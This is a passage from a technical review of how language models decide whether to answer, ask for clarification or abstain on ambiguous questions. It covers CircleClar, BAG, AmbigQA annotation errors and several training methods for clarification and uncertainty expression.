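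Valid answers and classes of clarifications therefore correspond one to one, provided that every valid answer has at least one clarification. By the first two requirements, each clarification leads to one valid answer. By the third, two clarifications belong to the same class exactly when they lead to the same answer, so each class has its own answer. Every valid answer has a class, since it has a clarification.

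The proof is short because most of the result follows from how the third requirement is defined. In practice, software can count answers, which are short and fairly easy to compare, without having to count the readings. If a user asks who wrote the stories behind *The Jungle Book*, the answer is Rudyard Kipling for every film, so the clarifications form one class and the model doesn't need to ask which film the user means.

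The definition also allows clarifications whose meaning is unrelated to the original question. Favreau directed *Iron Man* too, so "Who directed Iron Man?" would count as a clarification of the question about *The Jungle Book*. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible in theory but say it doesn't happen in practice, because the model writes each clarification from the original question and a candidate answer.

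### How CircleClar works

CircleClar goes from an answer to a clarification and back to an answer:

1. The model lists every answer that could be correct under a reasonable reading of the question. The software makes this request six times, and a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, merges answers with the same meaning.
2. For each candidate, the model writes a clarified question to which that candidate would be the only answer. The clarified question may not contain the answer unless the original question did.
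3. The model answers each clarified question ten times without seeing the candidate.
4. The software keeps a candidate if at least six of the ten new answers match it.

Here is how that could go for the question about the director, with invented figures:

| Candidate | Clarified question | Matches out of ten | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfgang Reitherman | Who directed the 1967 cartoon? | 10 | Keep |
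| Jon Favreau | Who directed the 2016 remake? | 9 | Keep |
| Stephen Sommers | Who directed the 1994 film? | 4 | Drop |
| Walt Disney | Who was in charge of the 1967 cartoon? | 2 | Drop |

Two answers remain, so the system should ask which film the user means. The check removed Disney because no reading of the question leads to that name, and Sommers because the model gave the name once but could not reproduce it reliably. It would not remove an error that the model makes consistently, such as always attributing the 1994 film to the same wrong director.

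The clarified question may also give away the answer, because the model sees the candidate while writing it and is prompted to add enough detail to single that candidate out. The prompt rules out the candidate's name but not facts about the person. For example, if the question mentioned "the remake by the director of Iron Man", the model could answer "Favreau" without knowing who directed the remake.

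With four candidates, CircleClar makes 6 + 4 + 4 × 10 = 50 calls to the model, not counting the calls to GPT-5.4-mini. Each further candidate adds another 11 calls. BAG makes 11 calls, ten to generate the samples and one to read them. If it asks a question and then samples again, it makes 22.

The difference in the amount of text is smaller, and may even be reversed. Annotated answers in AmbigQA average 2.5 words, so forty new answers of that length come to about 100 words, whereas ten full-length samples from Qwen3-14B come to about 1,000. However, every CircleClar call also has to process its own instructions, and the calls run in three stages, each of which has to wait for the previous one to finish.

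### How many of the answers CircleClar finds

Tang and colleagues tested CircleClar on 1,000 ambiguous AmbigQA questions, on AmbigQA-HQ (100 questions whose annotations they had checked and repaired) and on 96 ambiguous database requests. For each model, they worked out which of the annotated answers it could reliably give. They measured precision, the share of a method's answers that are in this set, and recall, the share of the set that the method found. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a model can reliably name Reitherman and Favreau, and a method returns those two and Disney, precision is 67%, recall is 100% and F1 is 80%.

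The table gives precision and recall on AmbigQA-HQ, in percent. Clarification ensembling first writes clarified questions, then samples answers to each. Here it keeps every answer whose probability is above a threshold.

| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty single answers | 54.4 / 69.2 | 66.6 / 67.4 | 84.2 / 58.0 |
| One request for a list | 39.9 / 80.0 | 60.3 / 74.6 | 79.2 / 68.6 |
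| Clarification ensembling | 54.6 / 74.7 | 69.1 / 75.8 | 78.5 / 84.8 |
| CircleClar | 72.8 / 73.7 | 81.9 / 75.5 | 80.9 / 67.6 |

CircleClar's advantage is precision, and it shrinks as models improve. With GPT-5.4-mini, CircleClar had an F1 of 74.1, compared with 63.9 for clarification ensembling, and it found exactly the right set of answers for 54% of the questions, compared with 31%. With GPT-5.5, CircleClar's F1 was 68.9, and a single request for a list scored 68.5. An average over 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so the clarified questions and repeated answers added no measurable benefit. Clarification ensembling scored higher, at 77.9, mainly because it found more of the answers.

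The same happened on the larger set. Clarification ensembling had higher precision and recall than CircleClar with both GPT models. With GPT-5.5, precision was 61.6% against 58.2%, and recall was 83.1% against 61.2%. But clarification ensembling had two advantages. Tang and colleagues chose its threshold separately for each model and dataset to give the best F1, while CircleClar used one threshold throughout. The prompts for clarification ensembling, unlike CircleClar's, also contained annotated AmbigQA examples.

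With GPT-5.5, CircleClar's recall was 67.6%, so on average it missed about a third of the answers the model could have given to the right clarified question. The check can only remove candidates, so it can't recover an answer missing from all six lists. Asking directly for alternatives reduces the problem of hidden readings but does not solve it. Recall is inflated for small models because it counts as 100% whenever the model can't give any of the annotated answers.

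In the database test, the model translates a request into SQL, a language for querying databases. A request for "the doctors and nurses on night shifts" might cover all the doctors or only those on nights. The database supplies the facts, so the hard part is finding the possible readings and writing the queries. CircleClar had an F1 of 56.4 with GPT-5.4-mini, just above the single list (53.3). It came second with GPT-5.5 (48.6 against 52.0 for the list) and with Qwen3-4B (42.6 against 44.4 for clarification ensembling). The test had only 96 requests, so these gaps are weak evidence that any method is better than another.

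There is better evidence that CircleClar rarely invents readings. On 100 clear AmbigQA questions, its F1 with Qwen3-4B was 68.7, compared with 54.2 for drawing fifty samples and 43.9 for clarification ensembling. With GPT-5.5, the four methods scored between 87.2 and 88.7.

No single setting suited every model. Asking for more lists helped the GPT models on AmbigQA-HQ but hurt the Qwen models, which mostly added wrong candidates. A threshold stricter than six out of ten generally helped the Qwen models and hurt GPT-5.5. More repeated answers did not reliably help any model.

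### One list or fifty samples

The comparison between fifty samples and one list matters beyond CircleClar because most of the methods so far start by sampling. The table shows F1 scores on AmbigQA-HQ.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty single answers | 33.1 | 43.6 | 55.5 | 61.8 |
| One request for a list | 23.4 | 41.4 | 59.4 | 68.5 |

With the GPT models, a single call scored higher than fifty samples. The gap was wider on the database requests, where GPT-5.4-mini scored 53.3 with one call and 36.1 with fifty samples. It was small on the 1,000 AmbigQA questions, where fifty samples scored slightly higher than one call with GPT-5.4-mini (39.6 against 38.3) and slightly lower with GPT-5.5 (44.8 against 46.9).

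Independent samples tend to repeat the model's most likely answer, because each one is generated without access to the earlier ones. An answer with a probability of 0.01 will be missing from a set of fifty samples about 61% of the time. In an extreme case reported in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 4 was asked 100 times for a short article about a well-known physicist and chose Stephen Hawking every time. Asking for a list of answers avoids this repetition, because the second item has to differ from the first.

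*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues, 2025) compares sampling solutions separately with asking for a list of them in one reply, using school mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B's solutions were much more varied when listed. The share of distinct word sequences rose from 44.5% to 73.1%, while accuracy barely changed (91% for separate samples, 90% for the list). Part of that rise comes from the lists being shorter, since two or three solutions repeat fewer phrases than four or five. Because each problem has one correct answer, the variety was in the wording and the working. The lists contained slightly fewer different final answers than the separate samples, so the study is only indirect evidence about ambiguous questions.

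Training can make listing answers more effective. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), a model trained to give several answers in one response produced nearly twice as many different answers as a model trained to give one, when both gave the same total number of answers. On medical questions, it used 56% as many tokens as the single-answer model.

This seems to contradict Kirchhof and colleagues, who found that asking a model to list all possibilities gave a poorer picture of its distribution than a single greedy answer did. However, they measured how closely a summary resembled the model's usual answers, so a possible but rare answer counted against the summary, whereas here it counts in the list's favour. A list is therefore a good way to find readings, at least with a strong model, but it doesn't show how often the model gives each one. Those frequencies help to show the model's confidence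 and its preferred reading.

### The three-way choice

The software chooses to abstain if its set of answers is empty, to answer if the set contains one answer, and to ask for clarification if it contains two or more. Tang and colleagues scored these choices by balanced accuracy, so a policy of always giving the same kind of reply gets 33%.

The comparison covered CircleClar, BAG and two prompts that ask the model to choose without showing it any samples. One prompt gave general criteria, and the other spelled out the rule based on what the model itself can answer. CircleClar did best in most combinations of model and dataset, while BAG stayed close to the constant policy in most of them. Spelling out the rule in the prompt brought little consistent improvement, which suggests that a model can't directly tell how many readings it could handle.

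Tang and colleagues also used the number of answers in the set as an ambiguity score. Overall, this score was better than earlier detectors at separating questions that were ambiguous for a given model from the rest. Most of the earlier detectors were close to chance, but even a perfect detector of world ambiguity would have had an AUROC of 0.5. Annotators had marked every question in both datasets as ambiguous, so such a detector would give them all the same score. A detector could do better only by picking up on the model's knowledge, and most of the earlier ones were not designed for that.

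The choice between the three replies was also tested only on questions with several annotated readings, whereas a real system also receives clear ones. The test on 100 clear questions measured which answers each method found but did not compare CircleClar with BAG.

It is also doubtful that the consistency check produced the better choices. When Tang and colleagues applied the same counting rule to answer sets from fifty samples, from a single list and from clarification ensembling, the ranking by choice alone was mixed. CircleClar's lead over BAG may therefore come more from the explicit counting rule than from the fifty calls. CircleClar was generally the best on AmbigQA-HQ only when a correct choice also required correct answers, such as at least two right ones before asking for clarification. This stricter scoring is more useful, because a system can decide to clarify after finding two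 answers that are both wrong, but it can't be applied to BAG, which doesn't produce a set of answers.

### Why BAG did well in one paper and badly in the other

Baan and colleagues found that BAG improved every model they tested, with two rounds of samples. The two papers measure different things, and they can score the same reply in opposite ways:

| Directors the model knows | Film the user means | Reply | Baan and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
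|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 only | 2016 | "Reitherman" | Wrong | Right |
| 1967 only | 2016 | Asks, then declines | Left out | Wrong |
| 1967 and 2016 | 1967 | "Reitherman" | Right | Wrong |
| Neither | 2016 | Declines | Left out | Right |

Baan and colleagues gave each simulated user one hidden intent and checked whether the final answer matched it. Tang and colleagues had no user and checked only whether the model chose the appropriate reply given what it knew.

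Balanced accuracy also gives a rare label a lot of weight. If GPT-5.5 could answer at least one reading of 95 of the 100 questions in AmbigQA-HQ, the other five would determine a third of its score. Accuracy on answered questions has the opposite weakness, because a system can raise it by declining often.

The papers have no model in common, either. If a strong model gives the same answer in nearly every sample, BAG will nearly always answer, which is a constant policy. The prompt also matters, but Tang and colleagues do not report which of BAG's three sets of instructions they used or how many samples they drew.

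These differences explain a lot, but probably not everything. Suppose a system declined exactly the questions its model couldn't answer, answered all the others and never asked for clarification. Its balanced accuracy would still be 67%. If BAG identified the questions its model couldn't answer as well as its own results suggest, it should have scored clearly above 33%. With these models, BAG either chose less accurately which questions to decline or hardly ever declined any. Running both methods on the same models with simulated users, and reporting coverage, would settle the question.

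The papers do agree about BAG's weak point. Baan and colleagues themselves conclude that it remains difficult to tell whether sampled answers differ because the question has several readings or because the model is guessing.

### How good is the yardstick?

The labels used to judge whether a choice was right come from a procedure very similar to CircleClar. For each annotated reading, the model answers the annotators' clarified question ten times at a temperature of 0.3. The annotated answer counts as one the model can give if at least nine of the ten responses match it. CircleClar does the same with clarified questions that the model wrote itself, but uses a threshold of six. Both procedures use GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether answers match, so the same judging mistakes can affect both.

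This gives CircleClar an advantage over methods that weren't designed around this definition of knowing an answer. It isn't fully circular, though, because CircleClar still has to find the readings and the correct answers without the annotations.

The definition is looser than "nine out of ten" suggests, because a low temperature makes a model repeat its guesses more consistently. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to the correct one of two names and 40% to the other, and a single token decides between them. At a temperature of 0.3, it gives the correct name about 79% of the time. That name then appears in at least nine of ten samples in 36% of cases, and in at least six of ten in 96%. Some answers that count as reliable are therefore lucky guesses, and CircleClar would keep nearly all of them.

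A more basic problem is that the labels can mark answering as correct when asking would be better. If a model can name only the director of the 1967 cartoon, the labels treat "Reitherman" as the right reply even if the user means the remake, because a clarifying question wouldn't help the model produce a second answer. But asking could still prevent a wrong answer. In the earlier decision rule, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −2, declining 0 and asking −0.2. If a share s of users mean the cartoon, answering straight away is worth s − 2 × (1 − s) = 3s − 2. Asking first, and declining if the user means another film, is worth s − 0.2. Asking is better unless at least 90% of users mean the cartoon.

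A model can follow this advice only if it has learned that the remake exists. Many models can probably recognise films whose directors they can't name, and Tang and colleagues list as a limitation that their sets leave out readings a model can recognise but not answer. A reply such as "Wolfgang Reitherman directed the 1967 cartoon" would be a sensible compromise, because it needs no extra turn from the user and anyone who meant the remake can see the mistake.

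The sets also treat all readings as equally likely, so the rule asks for clarification even when hardly anyone means the second one.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, object to defining ambiguity relative to a model, because the labels then depend on the choice of model and can change with every update. That is a real drawback for a dataset that many researchers share, but it seems right for a system's decision about what to say next to change once an updated model can name the remake's director. Lee and colleagues instead call a question ambiguous if it has valid answers that can't all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because the answer is Tbilisi or Atlanta, depending on which Georgia the user means. "Where is the Colosseum?" also has two valid answers, "Rome" and "Italy", but it isn't ambiguous because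 both are true under the same interpretation.

### Errors in AmbigQA's annotations

Both papers on the three-way choice depend on AmbigQA, and both report problems with it. The first four examples below come from Baan and colleagues, and the rest come from Tang and colleagues.

| Problem | Question | Annotated readings |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes over time | Who chairs the African Union Commission? | The people who took office in 2017, 2012 and 2008 |
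| Missing reading | When was the Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer film made? | 1948 and 1998, but not the well-known 1964 television special |
| Levels of detail | In which *Smallville* episode does Jonathan die? | The episode's title, and its number |
| Marginal reading | What was the population of Venice in 2018? | Total population, and population density |
| Unsupported reading | When did *The Haves and the Have Nots* start? | The series and the stage play, but also the dates of three episodes from 2017 |
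| Reading still ambiguous | Who is the girl in ZZ Top's "Legs" video? | One reading has three different women as its answer |
| Repeated answers | Who made the song "Total Eclipse of the Heart"? | Six versions of the question with only two answers between them |
| Wrong fact | When was the first *Texas Chainsaw Massacre* made? | July 1974, although filming took place in July and August 1973 |

Some of these follow from AmbigQA's purpose. Min and colleagues wanted systems to find every plausible answer, not to label when a system should ask the user something. They told annotators to rewrite questions about changing facts for up to three recent events before January 2018, which is why a question about the latest iPhone software has separate versions for 2017, 2016 and 2014. They also counted two-part questions as ambiguous. Those choices make sense for their task but cause problems when later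 researchers use the labels to decide whether a clarifying question was necessary.

Lee, Park and colleagues give the best idea of how common the problems are. They re-examined 2,000 AmbigQA questions and set aside 321 whose answers change over time. Among the remaining 1,679, they relabelled 206 of the 605 ambiguous questions (about a third) as unambiguous and 15 unambiguous questions as ambiguous, which left 414 ambiguous questions. They also corrected wrong or outdated answers in 73 questions and added missing answers in 56.

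Not all 206 are mistakes, because the new labels follow a stricter definition of ambiguity. AmbigQA marks a question about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine as ambiguous, since the answer could be a peak, a state or a country. Lee, Park and colleagues count these as one answer at three levels of detail. Two of the researchers labelled the same 150 questions from several sources and agreed on 88%, so annotators disagree fairly often even when they share a definition.

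Tang and colleagues built AmbigQA-HQ to avoid these errors. They chose 96 AmbigQA questions whose original wording allows several answers, such as whether a red bell pepper is a fruit (to a botanist) or a vegetable (to a cook), and wrote four new questions. They then removed unsupported readings, split those that were still ambiguous, merged duplicates, added missing readings and checked the answers.

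CircleClar's F1 was much higher with the cleaner labels. With GPT-5.4-mini it was 74.1 on AmbigQA-HQ and 46.6 on the 1,000 original questions, and with GPT-5.5 it was 68.9 and 49.3. Tang and colleagues plausibly attribute the gap to annotation errors. Under the original labels, a model that correctly dates the Rudolph television special to 1964 gets no credit for that answer, and its precision falls. Nor would any simulated user in the experiments by Baan and colleagues have had the 1964 special in mind.

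Even human annotators often disagreed about which answers belong on the list. When Min and colleagues compared two annotators' answers to the same question, the average F1 was only 60.8. Scores of just under 50 on the original questions look less poor beside that figure, though the comparison is loose because the figure also covers clear questions and isn't limited to what a model knows.

AmbigQA-HQ has its own weaknesses as a test. It contains only 100 questions, and CircleClar's designers edited them according to the three requirements on which the method is based. On the original questions, without those edits, clarification ensembling was better than CircleClar at finding the answers of both GPT models.

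## Training models to make the choice without sampling each time

With BAG, the model generates and then processes about 1,000 words of samples before each reply, and CircleClar can need fifty calls to the model. Developers can instead do the sampling once, before deployment, and train the model on the results so that it chooses its reply in a single pass. Researchers have turned samples into labels (examples of the right reply for the model to imitate) and into rewards (scores that make some replies more likely than others). None of the six training methods below teaches a model to abstain.

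### Labels from uncertainty

An early method took its labels from token probabilities instead of sampled answers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, relied on much the same idea as CircleClar, that ambiguity depends on which readings a model knows about. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the AmbigQA training questions, and the software sets aside those it got wrong. Answering an ambiguous question directly counts as wrong.
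2. The model rewrites each of these questions with more detail. If the tokens of the new version are more predictable to the model on average, by more than a set amount, the software treats the original as ambiguous for that model.
3. The model writes a clarifying question about the detail it added.
4. The researchers train the model on these examples and on an equal number of questions it had already answered correctly.

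For example, a model rewrote "How many pages in a brave new world?" to specify the 1932 edition, then asked which edition the user meant.

The table shows results on AmbigTriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that GPT-4o had made vague. Each cell gives two F1 scores, the first for answering clear questions correctly and the second for requesting clarification of ambiguous ones.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
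|---|---|---|
| Repetition among samples, no training | 53.1 / 72.6 | 29.5 / 17.0 |
| Training on all 10,036 human labels | 58.1 / 71.3 | 66.7 / 76.4 |
| Training on perceived ambiguity | 59.3 / 75.7 | 67.7 / 82.1 |

The method used 3,088 training examples for Llama 2 and 1,382 for Mistral, yet it did better than training on all the human labels. The gain was smaller when the answer depends on a location the question doesn't state. On those questions, Llama 2's score for asking for clarification rose from 41.5 to 43.1.

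The second step probably doesn't measure only ambiguity. A longer question usually contains more predictable words, such as "Huxley" after "Aldous", whether or not the extra detail makes the meaning clearer. The software also doesn't use the annotators' labels in this step, so a clear question that the model got wrong can become a training example of when to ask for clarification. A model should abstain on such a question, but Kim and colleagues allow only answers and clarifying questions.

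*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) also trains a model to answer or ask for clarification, but takes its labels from disagreement between models. Five different models each answer a question once, and the question counts as needing clarification if the semantic entropy of their answers is at least 0.45 nats. A 4/1 split gives 0.50 nats, so one answer that differs in meaning from the other four is enough.

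A language model separately judges whether the question lacks essential information, and another model decides between the two verdicts when they conflict, which happened for 52% of the training questions. When the final verdict is to ask for clarification, a model writes three candidate clarifying questions, each with a simulated reply. The five models then answer again, and the software keeps the candidate that lowers the entropy most. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 examples made this way, first by imitation and then with rewards for matching the labels.

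The table shows the percentage of cases in which different versions of the model were right about whether to ask for clarification. The three test sets contain factual questions and everyday requests, such as a request for gift ideas. The figures for always asking are the percentages of requests labelled as needing clarification.

| Policy | ClariLM-test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asking | 61.9 | 88.0 | 50.0 |
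| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 61.4 | 78.7 | 54.9 |
| Imitation, labels from disagreement only | 74.6 | 79.6 | 48.6 |
| Imitation, labels from the judge only | 73.4 | 76.9 | 51.4 |
| Imitation, combined labels | 79.6 | 85.2 | 62.0 |
| CLAIM (combined labels, then rewards) | 81.9 | 87.0 | 65.2 |

CLAIM learned something useful on ClariLM-test and CLAMBER, but on IN3 it did no better than a system that always asks for clarification. When trained only on labels from disagreement between models, the model scored slightly below chance on CLAMBER, so disagreement was not a reliable label by itself.

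Yang and colleagues also compared sampling one model repeatedly with using five models. On IN3, where 88% of requests needed clarification, repeated sampling marked 34% as needing it and the five models marked 73%. This fits the earlier finding that one model's samples often follow a single reading. But on CLAMBER, where 50% of requests needed clarification, repeated sampling marked too few (31%) and the five models marked too many (61%). These overall rates don't show whether either method picked the right requests.

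Different models also know different things, so they can disagree even when the question is clear. For example, four might name Merry Clayton while the fifth makes a mistake. The labels are also based on what these five models know, not on what the smaller model being trained knows, so it may learn to ask about readings of a question that it cannot answer.

### Rewards from simulated conversations

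Training on labels can teach a model to ask a question without teaching it whether the question is good. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary rating makes this worse. Raters compare a complete answer with a clarifying question before seeing what the question would lead to, so they tend to prefer the answer.

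Their method scores a clarifying question by simulating the rest of the conversation. It samples six candidate clarifying questions for each original question. For every annotated answer, a simulated user who wants that answer replies to the candidate, and the model then gives a final answer. The candidate's score is the share of these users who get the answer they wanted. A direct answer is scored by the share of users it would have satisfied, and it is preferred in a tie.

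Suppose one user wants the singer on the recording of "Gimme Shelter" and another wants the touring singer. Answering "Merry Clayton" scores 0.5. Asking "On the recording or on tour?" scores 1 if the model can give both names. If it can give only Clayton's, asking also scores 0.5, and the direct answer is preferred. The reward therefore depends on whether the model can answer correctly after the user replies, which a label marking the question as ambiguous does not show.

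The researchers then trained the model to make the higher-scoring reply in each pair more likely. The table shows how closely the final answers matched the ones users wanted, measured by F1 score on AmbigQA.

| Policy | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, rewards from ordinary ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
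| Always ask, rewards from later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Choose between answering and asking | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Rewards based on later answers improved the clarifying questions for all three models. But part of the advantage over answering directly is suspicious, because asking also helped with clear questions, raising Llama 2's score on them from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover the right answer in general. A likelier explanation is that the simulated user, GPT-4, knew the answer and gave hints. The researchers discarded only replies that contained the answer itself, so hints could remain. The same could have happened in the BAG experiments.

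The models learned much less about when to ask. Llama 2 answered 44% of the questions directly and scored 24.3, whereas answering a random 44% directly would have scored 23.4. Its choices matched the annotators' ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

A policy trained this way also has a fixed attitude to interruptions, although the decision rule for answering, clarifying or abstaining depends on how much the user minds being asked. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put that cost in the prompt. Their reward is

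reward = accuracy − α × clarifying questions − β × words in the final answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The prompt gives the model α, the penalty for asking a clarifying question, and β, the penalty for each word. The model can ask at most one question, and can finish with one answer or several.

Suppose the model knows both singers and users are equally split between the two readings. With a penalty of α = 20 for asking and β = 0.7 per word, naming only Merry Clayton is worth 50 − 2 × 0.7 = 48.6 on average. Asking and then giving the right name is worth 100 − 20 − 1.4 = 78.6, and a ten-word reply with both names is worth 100 − 7 = 93. If β rises to 5, the three values become 40, 70 and 50, so the model should ask instead.

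Berant and colleagues had one copy of Gemma 2 9B play the user and another play the assistant, and simulated 192 conversations for each interpretation of the user's request. They averaged the reward for each course of action over all the interpretations, so that the assistant would not learn to copy a guess that happened to fit one of them. They then trained the assistant on the best conversations that took the course of action with the highest average reward, and repeated the process three times.

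The trained model responded to the stated cost, as the shares of AmbigQA conversations with a clarifying question show:

| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty for asking rose. The trained model adjusted smoothly to penalties it had not seen in training. Its average reward on ambiguous questions was 6.6, compared with 3.6 for a version trained only to answer. On clear questions, the two earned about the same (31.4 and 31.0).

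The trained model was less accurate about individual questions. When raising α from 0 to 20 changed the best action, the model made the right change only 45% of the time. It also asked for clarification on about 26% of the clear questions, although this average includes conversations in which asking carried no penalty.

Under this reward, a wrong answer earns no points but loses none either. Adding a refusal to the list of replies would therefore change little, because a guess has some chance of earning points that a refusal would not. The same is true of the scores Zhang and colleagues use. To learn when to abstain, a model would need a reward in which a wrong answer scores lower than no answer, as with L in the decision rule.

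### Replies that show the alternatives

When a request has only a few interpretations, a model can answer all of them at once. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train a model to list up to five interpretations in one reply, each with its answer. The model has no separate option to ask for clarification or abstain.

During training, the model writes 16 replies to each question, and software compares the answers in each reply with the annotated ones. If the question is ambiguous, the reward is the share of annotated answers that the reply contains. If it is clear, the reward is the share of the reply's answers that are correct. A reply that names both Clayton and Fischer would get 1 for the original question about "Gimme Shelter", but 0.5 for the question about the recording.

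Saparina and Lapata used questions about a passage of text and requests to a database, so the model did not have to remember the facts. They also compared lists with independent samples from the same model, Qwen3 4B. The table covers ambiguous questions and gives the percentage of correct answers each method found and the percentage of questions for which it found every correct answer.

| Method | Passages | Databases |
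|---|---|---|
| One answer | 35.0 / 10.6 | 21.2 / 0.0 |
| Five independent samples | 41.9 / 17.9 | 24.2 / 0.0 |
| Ten independent samples | 43.8 / 18.7 | 24.2 / 0.0 |
| List without reasoning | 41.5 / 14.6 | 16.0 / 0.8 |
| List after reasoning | 58.5 / 35.8 | 23.8 / 2.3 |
| List after training | 78.9 / 61.8 | 82.4 / 71.8 |

Doubling the number of samples barely helped. Saparina and Lapata conclude that a model's output distribution does not inherently capture ambiguity, which would undermine every method that looks for different interpretations in ordinary samples. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they tested one small model, used settings that favour its most likely tokens (a temperature of 0.7 and a cut-off for improbable ones), and did not ask for reasoning in the sampling prompt.

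Without reasoning, listing up to five answers did slightly worse than taking five samples on the passages and clearly worse at finding answers on the databases, so the comparison doesn't show that listing is better in itself. Reasoning about possible readings gave listing its advantage on the passages, while only training produced a large gain on the databases. The trained 4B model found all the answers to 74.1% of the ambiguous database requests when it also wrote out the readings, compared with 16.0% for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. On a different set of database requests, which it had not trained on, its rate was 49.1%, up from 9.3% before training.

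The drawback is that the trained model tends to list too many answers. On clear questions about passages, only 41% of the answers it listed were correct, about the same as before training. The researchers had trained it on three ambiguous questions for every clear one. Without this rebalancing, 82% of the listed answers to clear questions were correct, but the model found all the answers to only 15.5% of the ambiguous ones, down from 61.0%. Training a model to look for different readings of a question also does not teach it the answers, and on AmbigQA, where it has to supply the facts itself, its F1 on ambiguous questions was only 13.6.

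A list also does not show which answers are guesses. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, train models to express their uncertainty in words, which tells the user more than a refusal. They sample ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and compare every answer with the other nine. The share of those nine that do not contradict the answer determines a phrase, from "impossible" through "possible" and "likely" to "certain". A second model rewrites the answer to include the phrase, and the researchers train the original model on the rewritten answers.

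They test this with a measure from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024), which found that the models of the time did poorly on it. The measure compares how certain an answer sounds with how far the samples agree with it. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the agreement. OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 normally, 0.58 when prompted to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. The trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of questions. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the set.

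The phrases still don't distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. If five samples name Clayton and five name Fischer, each answer agrees with four of the other nine, a share of 0.44, and gets the phrase "possible", whatever caused the split. A user told that the singer was possibly Merry Clayton will probably think the uncertainty is about the fact, when it may only be about which performance the user meant.

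Replies that use the lowest-confidence phrases read strangely. On the main test set, 54% of the trained OLMo2 13B's replies included a phrase marking the answer as impossible or almost impossible. Someone who asks who directed a film learns little from being told that a particular person almost certainly didn't. Software could replace such replies with a plain refusal, which would add abstaining with almost no extra work, but Eikema and colleagues tested only hedged answers.

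### What a trained model inherits

Whether training saves tokens depends on how many questions the model will answer. Creating 1,000 examples for CLAIM took about 5.7 million tokens, so its 10,000 examples took about 57 million. At 1.3 tokens per word, writing and rereading 1,000 words of samples for each question takes about 2,600 tokens, so 57 million tokens would cover BAG's samples for roughly 22,000 questions. A busy service would pass that number quickly, but a small one might never reach it. Unlike BAG, training also requires access to the model's weights or a provider that offers training.

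Training cannot remove an error that all the samples share. If ten samples give the same wrong name, the method of Eikema and colleagues produces a training example that states the name as certain. They acknowledge that their models can still be confidently wrong. CLAIM's five models can also share a misconception or miss the same reading, though its separate judge may catch some missing details. The rewards used by Zhang and colleagues, Berant and colleagues, and Saparina and Lapata offer more protection because software compares the answers with annotated ones, but this only helps with readings that the annotators found. The rewards from Zhang's and Berant's groups also count every annotated answer or reading equally, so a model can learn to ask about distinctions that few users have in mind.

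Labels based on a model's own samples can also go out of date. Suppose a model learns to say "possibly" about the Stones' touring singers because its samples disagreed. If later training teaches it the right name, new samples will agree, but the model may keep hedging. A model that learned to answer "Who directed *The Jungle Book*?" directly, because it knew only one of the films, may also keep doing so after it learns about the others.

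None of the six studies updated a model's knowledge and then tested its policy again. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used answers sampled from Llama 2 to create training questions for three models. Replacing human-derived questions with these raised the F1 score by 2.4 points for Llama 2, 1.5 for Llama 3 and 0.6 for Gemma. The gains differ only slightly, so this weakly supports the idea that samples are most useful to the model that produced them.

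Retraining can fix an outdated policy, and for small models it is fairly quick. Eikema and colleagues needed 15 hours to create the data for both versions of their method and about 2.5 hours to train each model on one high-end graphics processor. Someone still has to notice that the policy is outdated, which may not be clear from the trained model's replies alone. Drawing fresh samples for a small share of real questions would show where the model's choices no longer match its sampled answers.
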